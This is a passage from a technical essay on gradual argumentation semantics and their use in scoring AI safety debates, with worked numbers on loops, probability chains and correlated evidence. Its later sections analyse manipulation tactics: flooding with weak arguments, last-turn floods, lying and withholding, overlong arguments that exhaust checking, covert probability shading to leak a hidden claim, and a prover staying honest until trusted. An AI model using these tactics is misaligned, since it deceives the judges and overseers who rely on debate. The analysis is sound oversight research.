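Smaller steps still do not make the fixed point unique. In the mutual attack, the continuous version keeps the difference between the two strengths constant, so it reaches (0.5, 0.5) only because both arguments started at 1. If one of the base scores is 0.999 instead, the only fixed point is (1, 0), with the argument that had the slightly lower base score at 0. The debate with two arguments on each side is just as sensitive to small changes in base scores. With four equal base scores of 0.909, the continuous version settles at 0.366 each. Raising the base scores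 of a and c to 0.910 moves it towards the outcome in which they have about 0.89 and their opponents about 0.01.

Convergence is not certain either. Potyka reports in his tutorial that continuous models settled quickly on many graphs with loops, but he had neither a proof that they always do nor a counterexample. *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation* (Wang and Shen, 2026) still describes the theory as largely unknown.

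For DF-QuAD, at least, it is impossible to prove that scores always settle. A counterexample is a ring of five groups of four arguments, with base scores close to 0.9, in which every argument attacks all four in the next group. The only fixed point has all strengths near 0.264. Near this point, a small imbalance between the groups grows by about 16% per unit of time as it travels round the ring. Unless the groups start out perfectly balanced, the strengths keep rising and falling. Rings of genes that switch one another off behave the same way. Real debates are unlikely to have this structure, so the good experimental results may still be a fair guide to practice.

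### Semantics designed for loops

Wang and Shen ensure that scores settle on every graph by giving each argument two numbers. Its acceptability starts at the base score and rises with its supporters, while its rejectability starts at 0 and rises with its attackers. An argument's force on others is its acceptability divided by the sum of 1 and its rejectability. They define three semantics of this kind: one considers only the strongest attacker and supporter, another gives priority to the number of attackers and supporters, and a hybrid uses both number and strength. They prove that each semantics has exactly one solution, which repeated updates always reach. On 3,000 random graphs with up to 3,000 arguments each, no calculation took more than 13 rounds.

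When two arguments with base scores of 1 attack each other, each ends with an acceptability of 1 and a rejectability of 0.414 under the semantics that considers only the strongest arguments. Attacks never lower acceptability, so the user has to decide how strong an argument is when it is both fully acceptable and partly rejectable. Wang and Shen leave combining the two numbers to future work. The force already combines them, but it stays above half the base score no matter how many attackers there are, so using it as the final strength would bring back Potyka's trade-off.

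Alfano and colleagues show that Double-ReLU scores can fail to settle on general graphs, for example when each of two arguments attacks itself and supports the other. For a smoothed version, they prove convergence if the constant γ, which sets how much attackers and supporters count, is below 2/(3d), where d is the largest number of arrows into any one argument. If the formula divides by the larger of the two sides' totals instead of their sum, the limit is 1/d. The updates often converge without meeting these conditions, but the standard γ of 1 meets neither, even when d = 1. A γ small enough to meet the first condition also keeps every strength within about a third of its base score.

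Their other theorem is too strong as stated, though it would be more useful. Under it, scores converge for any positive γ if no argument belongs to more than one loop. Two arguments that attack each other form a single loop, but with base scores of 1 and γ = 4, their scores under the smoothed formula alternate between nearly 1 and nearly 0. With γ = 1, both scores settle at about 2/3. In tests with γ = 1 on the same random graphs that Wang and Shen used, the new semantics converged at least 95% of the time.

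### Loops in AI debate

A debate in which every statement answers one earlier statement is a tree, so it has none of these problems. Loops appear when someone turns the transcript into a graph of distinct claims. If the graph includes both debaters' answers, these normally form a loop by attacking each other, because at most one can be right. A loop also forms if one debater cites a sensor reading to support a model, later cites the model to show that the sensor works, and the graph merges the two statements about the sensor into one claim. Using a subclaim twice does not create a loop by itself.

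Automatic systems may well produce graphs with loops. *ArbGraph* (2026) extracts claims from retrieved documents, links them by support and contradiction, and scores their credibility iteratively before a language model writes an answer. When two claims contradict each other, representing the contradiction as attacks always creates a loop, because each claim attacks the other.

When two rival answers attack each other, their scores settle under all three common semantics, except DF-QuAD with base scores of 0 or 1, because each answer receives only one arrow from inside the loop. Scores are more likely to keep changing when several strong arguments on each side all contradict one another, as they might in a thorough debate. A training scheme needs a rule for debates whose scores don't settle, because otherwise it cannot compute a reward.

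Some researchers avoid the problem of scores that don't settle. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) defines its semantics only for graphs without loops, and *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) leaves final strengths undefined when the updates don't converge. Excluding circular support loses little, because two sources that only vouch for each other add no evidence.

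Removing loops does more harm when two arguments attack each other, because someone has to delete one of the two attacks. If both arguments have base scores of 0.9, DF-QuAD gives each a final score of 0.474 when both attacks stay. When only one stays, the attacker scores 0.90 and its target 0.09. Keeping only the later statement's attack on the earlier one makes whoever speaks last win, even though the rule seems neutral.

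Letting the debaters repeat their rebuttals as new statements does not remove this advantage. The graph is then a chain without loops, and the strength of the opening argument is 0.09 after one rebuttal, 0.819 after two, 0.163 after three and 0.753 after four. The looped calculation gives the same values round by round, so a limit on the length of the debate only determines which value is final. Even after ten rebuttals, one more would lower the opening argument's strength from 0.62 to 0.34.

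## Long chains of probable steps and evidence that is not independent

Suppose a debater's case for replacing the bridge has ten steps, all necessary and each 95% likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If nobody knows how they depend on one another, the chance could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

The lower limit comes from adding up the doubts. Each step has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed 10 × 5% = 50%, and it equals 50% only if no two steps are ever false together. The upper limit comes from the weakest step, because all ten cannot hold more often than any one of them does. The chance reaches 0.95 if the steps always fail together, perhaps because they all rely on one survey. For steps with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

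1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ P(all steps hold) ≤ the smallest of the pᵢ.

The philosopher Ernest Adams stated the lower limit as a rule about valid arguments. He defined a statement's uncertainty as 1 minus its probability. The conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, because a valid argument can have a false conclusion only if it has a false premise. To guarantee a conclusion at 90% from ten premises, a debater needs premises that average 99%. With twenty premises at 95%, the lower limit on the conclusion's probability is zero.

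A claim can still be more probable than the argument for it, because the bridge might need replacing for a reason the argument leaves out. If the probability that all ten steps hold is 0.60, and the claim would have a 0.30 probability of being true if at least one step failed, the claim's probability is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.72.

### The weakest link

A rival view takes the upper limit as the answer, however the steps are related. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, calls this the weakest link principle. If there are no other relevant arguments, an argument justifies its conclusion as strongly as its weakest premise or inference. A chain of steps at 95% each therefore has a strength of 95%, whether it has ten steps or a thousand.

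In earlier work, he defended the principle with the example of an engineer who designs a bridge by combining a hundred independent pieces of information about materials, loads and weather, each 99% certain. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. He argued that if this stopped her from using them together, nobody could build bridges.

Errors can accumulate even when people reason from many premises at once. Engineers add a margin of safety, so a girder can hold even if several of the hundred figures are slightly off. The probability that the engineer's conclusion is right can therefore be far above 0.37, the probability that all hundred figures are exactly right.

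In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the probability that a given ticket will lose is 0.999999. The weakest link principle would give the same strength to the conclusion that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. Pollock avoids this by letting the beliefs about individual tickets defeat one another. One ticket must win, so if all the others lose, the remaining ticket wins. The beliefs that the other tickets will lose are therefore a reason against believing that this one will lose. The same is true of every ticket, so none of the beliefs is justified.

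In *Is There a Viable Account of Well-Founded Belief?*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2009) argues that this kind of theory leads either to scepticism about a great many beliefs or to distinctions between lotteries that make no difference to the evidence. A guaranteed lottery has two million tickets and exactly one winner. An open lottery has a million tickets, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance, so there may be no winner. A ticket has the same chance of winning in both. In the guaranteed lottery, the beliefs that particular tickets will lose defeat one another. In the open lottery, the chance that any ticket wins is only about 39%, so nothing defeats these beliefs. The weakest link principle then gives "no ticket will win" a strength of 0.9999995, although its probability is about 0.61.

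If the beliefs in the open lottery could defeat one another too, any large set of beliefs that might well contain an error would lose its justification, and most of what people believe belongs to such a set. In the preface paradox, for example, an author who is 99% sure of each of 300 statements in a book admits in the preface that it probably contains mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance that the book has none is about 5%, but the weakest link principle assigns a strength of 0.99 to the conclusion that every statement is true.

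Wei and Prakken found other possibly counterintuitive results in Pollock's way of computing degrees of justification, and proposed a modified definition.

In an AI debate, the weakest link principle would favour obfuscated arguments. In the example with 1,024 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, each subclaim has a probability of about 0.999. The weakest link principle gives the whole argument 0.999 and the product gives 0.37, but the true probability that all the subclaims hold is 0. Only Adams's rule shows that the probability could be this low, because it adds up the subclaims' uncertainties, which total 1. The subclaims are related in the worst possible way, because no two are ever false together.

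### Support chains and needed premises

Gradual semantics do something stranger with a long chain, because they let its length count in its favour. Suppose each argument in a chain has a base score of 0.5 and supports the next. Under DF-QuAD, the first has a strength of 0.5, the second 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the third 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. In general, if an argument has base score w and one supporter of strength x, its distance from 1 is

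1 − [w + (1 − w)x] = (1 − w)(1 − x).

With w = 0.5, each step halves the distance to 1. After ten steps, the conclusion has a strength of 0.999, whereas the probability that ten independent, necessary steps all hold, at 50% each, is about one in a thousand. Even if the first argument's strength is reduced to 0, the conclusion's strength falls only to 0.998. Strength also rises along the chain under quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics, but it levels off at about 0.648 and 0.609, respectively.

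The formula works as intended. A support arrow represents extra evidence for an argument that already has some strength of its own, so it should raise that strength. The mistake is to use the arrow for a premise that the conclusion requires. Anyone who turns a debate transcript into a QBAF has to tell these two kinds of reason apart, even though the word "because" can introduce either.

A QBAF can represent needed premises if it starts from the doubts. Give the conclusion a base score of 1 and no supporters. For each premise with probability pᵢ, add an attacker with a base score of 1 − pᵢ, which stands for the possibility that the premise is false. DF-QuAD combines the attackers into

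1 − (1 − (1 − p₁)) × … × (1 − (1 − pₙ)) = 1 − p₁p₂…pₙ.

The net support is −(1 − p₁p₂…pₙ), so the final strength is 1 − (1 − p₁p₂…pₙ) = p₁p₂…pₙ, the product of the premises' probabilities. For ten premises at 95%, the final strength is 0.599.

Changing the aggregation function while keeping DF-QuAD's influence function gives the other two answers as well.

| How the ten doubts of 0.05 combine | Combined attack | Strength of the conclusion | When this is the right probability |
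|---|---|---|---|
| only the largest counts | 0.05 | 0.95 | the premises always fail together |
| DF-QuAD's formula | 0.401 | 0.599 | the premises are independent |
| the sum, up to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no two premises fail together |

Choosing an aggregation function therefore means making an assumption about dependence. Other semantics give numbers that can't be interpreted as reflecting such an assumption. For example, quadratic energy gives the conclusion a strength of 0.80, and the Euler-based semantics gives it a strength of 1.

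This method gives only the probability that the whole argument holds, because a base score of 1 means that the conclusion stands unless a premise fails. If the claim might be true for other reasons, someone has to add their contribution separately, as in the calculation that gave 0.72.

### Lines of argument that lose force with length

Some semantics deliberately weaken long lines of argument to model how people respond to them. *A parametrized ranking-based semantics compatible with persuasion principles* (Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that audiences lose track of how distant arguments are related. It cites a study by Tan and colleagues of ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. In that study, arguments more than ten replies (five rounds of back-and-forth) away from another argument had no effect in the debate.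 The threads themselves may explain this as much as memory does, because if two people are still arguing after five rounds, probably neither will change their mind.

Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2017), in *Une Sémantique Graduée Paramétrique pour la Persuasion*, give the formula for graphs that contain only attacks. Each argument passes its value along every path of arrows that leads away from it. The value changes sign at each arrow, because an attacker's attacker is a defender, and it shrinks by a factor δ between 0 and 1. The score of an argument x is

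its own value + the sum, over all distances i, of (−δ)^i × (the total value of the arguments i arrows away from x).

At first, arguments without attackers have a value of 1 and all others have 0. If two arguments tie, a second calculation gives the attacked ones a positive value too. The scores serve only to rank the arguments.

With δ = 0.95, an unattacked argument ten arrows away keeps 0.95¹⁰ of its effect, or about 0.60, the same as for ten steps that are each 95% probable. But δ discounts for distance, even if every argument on the way is certain, so a sound ten-step proof loses as much as ten guesses. With δ = 0.7, only about 3% of the effect is left after ten arrows. The user can choose δ so that arguments beyond a certain distance have no noticeable influence. In one example with six arguments, a δ of 0.12 limits noticeable influence to five arrows.

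Under the same semantics, speakers can raise the score of their own claims by mentioning objections and answering them. Suppose a seller praises a diesel car, mentions the objection that diesel engines perform less well than petrol ones, and gives two replies. The praise then has a score of 2δ², from two defenders at a distance of two. With δ = 0.95 this is 1.805, more than the score of 1 for an unattacked argument. With δ = 0.7 it is 0.98, so the unattacked argument ranks higher.

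Bonzon and colleagues conclude that a persuader should prefer several alternative lines of defence to a couple of long ones. This is plausible as a prediction about human audiences, but it would be a poor scoring rule for a debate about the truth. A debater trained to win over human judges may still learn to follow it, which would put truths that need long arguments at a disadvantage.

### Too many stages

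Multiplying probabilities can also make a conclusion look much too unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination the following year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, cited this forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

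According to Yudkowsky, people hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 1, so listing enough stages can make almost any event look improbable. They also forget to estimate each stage's probability assuming that the earlier stages have happened. For example, a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and has a better than even chance at the fourth. Finally, people treat every stage as necessary when the event could happen another way.

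The second error can be large. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be durable, with a 90% chance at every stage, or fragile, with a 10% chance. Before the race starts, the candidate has a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%. But a durable candidate gets through all six stages with probability 0.9⁶ = 0.53, and a fragile one almost never does, so the right answer is about half of 0.53, or 27%. Events with a 2% chance do happen, so one surprising nomination doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the calculation was unsound whatever the result.

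Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a well-known estimate of AI risk, has the same form. It divides a route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given those above |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation. | 65% |
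| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

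The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The reviewers he invited gave estimates from far below 1% to more than 75%. Nate Soares, who was at the top of that range, has since argued that the long list of requirements applies to avoiding a catastrophe, because many things have to go right and a failure in any of them could cause one.

Because Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, multiplying them does not assume independence. The method is exact if the inputs are right, so the dispute is about those inputs and what the six premises leave out. Small changes to the inputs can greatly change the result. For example, halving the doubt about every premise, so that 65% becomes 82.5% and 40% becomes 70%, raises the result from 5% to 29%. Someone who suspects Carlsmith of choosing probabilities too close to the middle out of caution can therefore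 reach a high estimate without finding a serious mistake in any of them, and a sceptic can reach a very low one by lowering each a little.

Other routes to catastrophe are easier to include. The probability that the first two premises are true and the third is false is 0.52 × 0.60 = 0.31. If careless developers would still cause a catastrophe in 3% of those cases, that adds about one percentage point. Carlsmith's 5% estimate was not meant to cover every danger from AI, so a debater who quotes it as the total risk makes the mistake Yudkowsky describes, even if Carlsmith didn't.

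Soares's reversal suggests a test for such debates. Suppose one debater splits the catastrophe into six stages and gets 5%, and the other splits a safe outcome into ten requirements at 90% each and gets 35%. The two outcomes cover all the possibilities, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, not 40%. At least one side has underestimated conditional probabilities or ignored alternative routes. In prover-estimator debate, the prover's bets are a similar check on the estimator's numbers, although instability makes the reward small when a claim needs all its subclaims.

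### Several reports from one source

Debaters can avoid long chains by offering several separate pieces of evidence, any one of which would be enough to support the claim. Dependence then weakens the argument, because pieces that fail together cannot make up for one another. In a chain, where the claim needs every step, dependence helps, because ten steps that are each 95% likely can all hold with probability 0.95 if they always fail together.

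The simplest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. The inspectors' finding of cracks had a likelihood ratio of 3, which raised the credence in the bridge claim from 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose a consultant who has read their report now tells the council that the bridge needs replacing. If the council multiplies the odds by 3 again, its credence reaches 0.90. But the consultant would have said much the same after reading that report whether or not the bridge was failing, so the council should use a ratio that measures only what the testimony adds to the report. If the consultant agrees with such a report in 95% of the cases where it is right about the bridge and in 90% of those where it is wrong, that ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and the credence rises only to 0.76.

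Pollock denies that two arguments for a conclusion can justify it more strongly than the stronger one alone. This seems too strict when inspectors have worked separately, but it is right in the consultant's case. It also requires anyone who counts agreement as extra support to show that the witnesses did not simply copy each other.

DF-QuAD takes the opposite default and always gives credit for additional support. Two reports of strength 0.8 combine to 0.96 and raise the bridge claim from 0.5 to 0.98, whether or not they rely on the same photographs. Adding an objection to the graph only partly solves the problem. If an objection of strength 0.5, that the camera was faulty and both reports are therefore worthless, attacks each report, both fall to 0.4, they combine to 0.64, and the claim scores 0.82. This calculation treats the objection as if it could succeed against one report and fail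 against the other. Because both reports depend on the same camera, the objection must succeed against both or neither, so the combined support should be half of 0.96, or 0.48, which gives the claim a strength of 0.74.

### A shared blind spot

Dependence between pieces of evidence also affects prover-estimator debate. In the June 2025 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed how to make an unstable argument stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. Each piece has to be almost certainly right even to someone who knows the other pieces. They note that nobody can verify this independence by questioning the judge. Independence matters for safety as well as usefulness, because the debate then settles what the majority of the evidence indicates, which answers the original question only if the independence assumption holds.

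*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 forum post, works out what happens when pieces of evidence are not independent. If three independent pieces are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time, and this figure quickly approaches 0 as more pieces are added. But if all the pieces share a flaw, such as reliance on the same bad source, they might all be wrong together 5% of the time. Each piece is still right 95% of the time, so checking the pieces one by one reveals nothing unusual. The majority, however, is now wrong 5% of the time, and adding more pieces with the same flaw doesn't reduce that figure.

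The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the average of s votes varies as much as the average of

s / (1 + (s − 1)r)

independent votes. For r = 0.01, this number never exceeds 100, even with billions of votes. The post also gives a limit on how often the majority can be wrong, which follows from the error rate and the correlation alone. With an error rate of 5%, the limit is about 0.2% for a correlation of 0.01 and 2.3% for a correlation of 0.1. A hundred truly independent votes would practically never produce a wrong majority, so the comparison with 100 votes makes even a small correlation look safer than it is.

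According to the post, nobody who works on debate has checked its argument. The argument wrongly describes the shared blind spot as the worst case. A blind spot that affects just over half of the pieces at a time, chosen at random, makes the majority wrong almost twice as often. If it occurs just under 10% of the time, each piece is still wrong only 5% of the time, but the majority is wrong whenever it occurs. No pattern of errors can make the majority wrong more than 10% of the time. At least half the pieces must be wrong whenever the majority is, so a higher rate would require the pieces to be wrong more than 5% of the time on average.

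The post addresses the June 2025 construction, which predates the corrected definition of stability. That definition allows for errors that occur together. Under it, a majority vote over unanimous evidence has ρ = 2, the same factor of two as between 5% and 10%, so correlated evidence doesn't make the vote unstable. But the prover can no longer claim that a thousand pieces of evidence are much safer than three without a separate reason to think they are independent.

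The post suggests that a blind spot shared by many subclaims, which is likely if one model writes all the evidence, would be worse still. Whether it is worse depends on how the subclaims combine. If a claim needs all twenty of its subclaims and each has an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one fails 64% of the time. If a single shared blind spot makes them all fail together, the chance of any failure is only 5%. A shared blind spot does more harm when the claim needs only most of its subclaims, because too few remain to support it when many fail at once.

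As a partial defence, the post proposes estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and not relying on a vote if the resulting limit is too high. This requires a record of debates in which someone later found out which pieces of evidence were wrong. The post concedes that a patient prover could keep its evidence independent until it had earned the judge's trust.

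## Flooding and other ways to manipulate a cumulative score

The consultant who repeated the inspectors' report meant no harm, but a debater rewarded for the final strength of a claim has a reason to repeat arguments deliberately. Under a semantics that obeys strict monotonicity, adding another weak argument for the claim always raises its strength, unless that strength is already 1. Flooding means winning by the number of arguments rather than their quality.

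Suppose the bridge claim has a base score of 0.5, and a debater supports it with ten arguments of strength 0.2, such as remarks that the bridge looks old. DF-QuAD combines their strengths into 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893, which raises the claim to 0.946. Quadratic energy adds the strengths to get a net support of 2, so h is 4/5 and the claim gets 0.90. If only the strongest supporter counts and DF-QuAD is otherwise unchanged, the claim gets 0.60, the same as with one supporter.

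| Supporters of strength 0.2 | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Strongest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10, against one attacker of strength 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The last row shows ten poor arguments outweighing one good objection under both cumulative semantics. The opponent can't easily undo this by refuting the poor arguments. Under DF-QuAD, completely refuting one of the ten lowers the claim's score only from 0.946 to 0.933, and the opponent has to refute nine to bring it back to 0.60. Under quadratic energy, the first weak argument adds only 0.02 but the third adds 0.06, so a debater who has started flooding gains more by continuing.

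Counting only the strongest supporter removes these gains, but it also stops independent evidence from accumulating. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, justify raising a credence from 0.5 to 0.98, but ten versions of one such piece justify only 0.60. The strongest-only rule gives 0.60 in both cases, which is far too low for the independent evidence, and DF-QuAD gives 0.946 in both, which is far too high for the repeated evidence.

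If a debater wins by reaching a threshold, the timing of the arguments matters too. In *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026) call a claim "live" if it reaches the threshold at the end of the debate and "safe" if it is never below the threshold. A reward for the final strength requires only that the claim is live, so a debater can save a flood of arguments for the last turn, when the opponent has no time to reply. Requiring safety would prevent this, but an honest debater could then lose because of an early objection later shown to be worthless. Ganguly and colleagues prove that the two properties coincide when new arguments never attack or support old ones, a condition most debates don't meet. In one of their graphs, strengthening a single argument first raises a claim's strength and then lowers it.

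### Do judges reward quantity?

A judge who reads the debate without using a formula may also reward extra arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. In the "verbosity" version, one side gave an additional supporting reason. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the experiment could separate the effect of the extra reason from the effect of being right.

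The extra material moved judges towards the side that used it by 11.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so the shift could be due to chance. When Liu and colleagues pooled this result with those for three other tactics (anchoring judges on early information, logical fallacies and jargon), the shift was 8.6 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 14.2. They kept only debates in which the tactic won over at least one of six model judges and drove none away, so an ordinary extra reason may have less effect. Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side using a tactic. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

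Most of the evidence on model judges comes from outside debate. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a comparison of spoken dialogue systems, reports that the bias towards longer responses was 17.3% in model judges and 12.9% in people. Some of this preference may be justified, because a longer answer can be more useful. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) comes closer to isolating the unjustified part, using models that compare two answers to a question about an image. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 50% of cases, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

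If models have the same tendency in debates, a QBAF whose base scores come from a model would reward quantity twice, because padding would raise an argument's base score and the aggregation function would give credit for each additional argument.

### Agents that try to move a score

*Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet, 2022) simulates debates in which several agents try to move the strength of one claim, the issue. The public graph starts with only the issue, which has a strength of 1. In each round, every agent may add one argument that attacks something already in the graph, and the h-categoriser then recomputes the issue's strength. Each agent knows only some of the arguments, and its target is the issue's strength in its own private graph. It adds an argument if doing so brings the public strength closer to that target. Once the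 public strength is close enough, the agent adds only arguments that keep it there.

After each round, agents can learn one another's arguments, and they more readily learn those that favour their own view. The debate ends when nobody wants to add anything. In a small two-agent example, one agent has a target of 0.75, but the debate ends at 0.43 because that agent has used all three of its arguments.

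The researchers ran 1,000 debates for each of six hypotheses, with seven agents and a random tree of 20 arguments. In a second version, agents also voted for the arguments they knew and against the others. An argument's base score then ranged from about 0.08, if everyone voted against it, to 0.92, if everyone voted for it. The minimum is above 0 so that trolls cannot vote an argument out of the debate. The table shows the correlations for four of the hypotheses.

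| Correlation between | Without votes | With votes |
|---|---|---|
| the number of arguments an agent knows at the start and its final distance from its target | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| the number of agents with identical knowledge and their average final distance from their target | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| agents' readiness to learn and their average final distance from their targets | −0.70 | −0.53 |
| agents' readiness to learn and the gap between the outcome and the issue's strength in all the private graphs combined | −0.55 | −0.06 |

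Agents who knew more arguments ended closer to their targets. Large groups of identical agents gained much less from their size, because the public graph contains each argument only once. One might expect votes to help such groups, but the correlation became slightly weaker. Votes also removed the tendency for outcomes to approach the agents' combined view as they learned more. (The article prints the correlation for known arguments with the same five decimals in both versions, which suggests a copying error.)

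These results support the idea that having more to say is an advantage, but they are weak evidence about flooding. The agents never repeated or invented arguments, and each aimed for a particular strength rather than the highest possible one. An agent that knows almost every argument also has a target close to the strength in the full graph, so the debate can end near that target even if the agent influenced no one.

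### Lying and withholding

Debaters can also manipulate a score by lying or by hiding what they believe. In *Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates*, Kontarinis and Toni define a lie as adding an attack or support that is missing from the debater's private graph. A debater hides something by passing when a move from their private graph would have changed the issue's strength.

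Nobody can see the private graphs, so Kontarinis and Toni look for signs of lying and hiding in users' public behaviour. Activity is the share of turns in which a user does not pass. Opinionatedness is the size of a user's net effect on the issue's strength, divided by the sum of the sizes of the user's individual effects. It is 1 if every move pushes the same way and 0 if the moves cancel out. Classifiability measures how closely the user's moves match the nearest of several known viewpoints. They expected liars to be active, opinionated and hard to classify, and hiders to be inactive and opinionated.

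They tested this on 100,000 simulated debates with 12 users each, scored with QuAD. Some users could lie, some could hide, some could do both and some neither. Of the users flagged as liars, 69% had lied more than average, whereas a third of all users had, but the test for lying missed 59% of the above-average liars. The test for hiding was less precise. Only 52% of the users it flagged had hidden more than average, and it missed 46% of all users who had.

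Opinionatedness would not distinguish honest from dishonest debaters in an AI debate with two assigned sides, because an honest advocate also pushes the score in one direction. In the simulation, honest users made moves that hurt their own side when they had no others left, but a debater training to win would learn to avoid such moves. Debate instead relies on the opponent to supply whatever a debater withholds.

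### Arguments that take too long to check

An opponent can refute only what it has time to examine. Denzinger's *Malicious Argumentation* summarises work with Kuipers on debaters who exploit this limit. Before accepting an argument, an agent has to check, for example, that the argument's premises are consistent and that it attacks its target. If the arguments are written in first-order logic, a standard formal language, no procedure can settle these questions in every case. The agent therefore stops checking after a fixed amount of computation and applies a default.

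If the default is to accept an argument when the check runs out of time, a debater can get a phony argument accepted by making it too complicated to check. If the default is to reject, valid arguments that take too long to check fail too, and Denzinger warns that an agent who keeps rejecting valid arguments will become isolated.

A judge who assigns base scores faces the same choice. If the judge gives every unread argument 0.5, ten of them raise a claim from 0.5 to 0.9995 under DF-QuAD. If the judge gives them 0, a debater whose honest case is long gets no credit for the part the judge did not reach. Flooding and exhaustion reinforce each other, because each new argument adds to the score and leaves the judge less time to check the others.

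### Shading a stated probability

Debaters who state probabilities can manipulate a debate without adding any arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' check on these probabilities allows small errors, and Holland and colleagues study what a debater can do within that tolerance. In their example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, but the debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win honestly and still adjust its probabilities slightly to hint at the claim about maintenance.

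In the formal version, the debater adds a small amount Δ to every probability if the hidden claim is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. Holland and colleagues prove that if the opponent is honest and Δ is below 1/(16d), the debater's chance of winning is within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the procedure under debate ends in "yes". Here d = 150K, where the constant K measures how sensitive the procedure is to changes in single judgements. For K = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points.

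Such a tiny change reveals almost nothing in one round, but the total information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until the transcript contains a fixed share of the information about the hidden claim. A debater who halves Δ therefore needs four times as many rounds. A larger Δ reveals more in each round but makes a successful challenge more likely. The verdict on the bridge's safety can stay correct throughout, so checking verdicts would not expose the shading.

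The proposed remedy gives the opponent a second kind of challenge, a claim that the debater's probabilities over the last W rounds are too high or too low on average. This catches a steady shading of at least 1/(d√W), so detecting a shading of 1/(16d) takes a window of 256 rounds. For a true claim, a debater who does not shade still wins with probability at least 3/5, while one who shades this much wins with probability at most 1/150. These results are theorems rather than experimental findings. The judge has to do more work, sampling opinions for every round in the window. Because the check uses a signed average, a debater could pass it by shading upwards in some rounds and downwards in others, following a prearranged pattern.

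A QBAF has no rule that keeps scoring errors small, so a debater can change the verdict by slightly inflating the scores of many arguments. Suppose ten supporters and ten attackers all deserve a base score of 0.2, which leaves the claim at 0.5. If the debater supporting the claim gets its ten arguments accepted at 0.25, the claim rises to 0.53 under DF-QuAD and 0.60 under quadratic energy.

### Defences and what they cost an honest debater

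Several rules could make flooding less effective. The two simulations included only one of them, the merging of exact copies, so most of the drawbacks below come from arithmetic rather than observed debates.

Merging duplicates turns ten copies into one argument and returns the claim to 0.60. A debater can get around this by rewording the copies. A looser test for duplicates would harm honest debaters, because a judge cannot tell from the wording whether two arguments share a source. Two inspectors who worked separately may describe the same cracks in almost the same words. With a strength of 0.8 each, their findings raise the claim to 0.98 under DF-QuAD, but to only 0.90 if the judge merges them. In the simulation by Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues, merging did limit what identical agents could gain, but those agents did not try to disguise their copies.

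Limiting each side to three arguments would cap the flood's score at 0.74. But an honest debater with ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, could then justify a credence of only 0.77 instead of 0.98. A limit also favours claims that are quick to make and slow to refute. Debaters can evade the limit by putting several reasons into one argument. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, each side had three turns, and the verbose side fitted its additional reason into them.

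Subtracting a penalty for each argument stops a flood once the penalty exceeds what the next argument would add to the score. With a penalty of 0.05, a debater under DF-QuAD would stop after four arguments of strength 0.2, because the fifth adds only 0.04. The penalty would also discourage an honest debater from presenting a third finding of strength 0.8, which adds 0.016. It would discourage rebuttals too, since refuting one of the ten weak arguments gains the opponent only 0.013. Penalizing only arguments that the opponent refutes would avoid both problems, but an honest debater would then lose points for evidence that was reasonable to present and turned out to be wrong.

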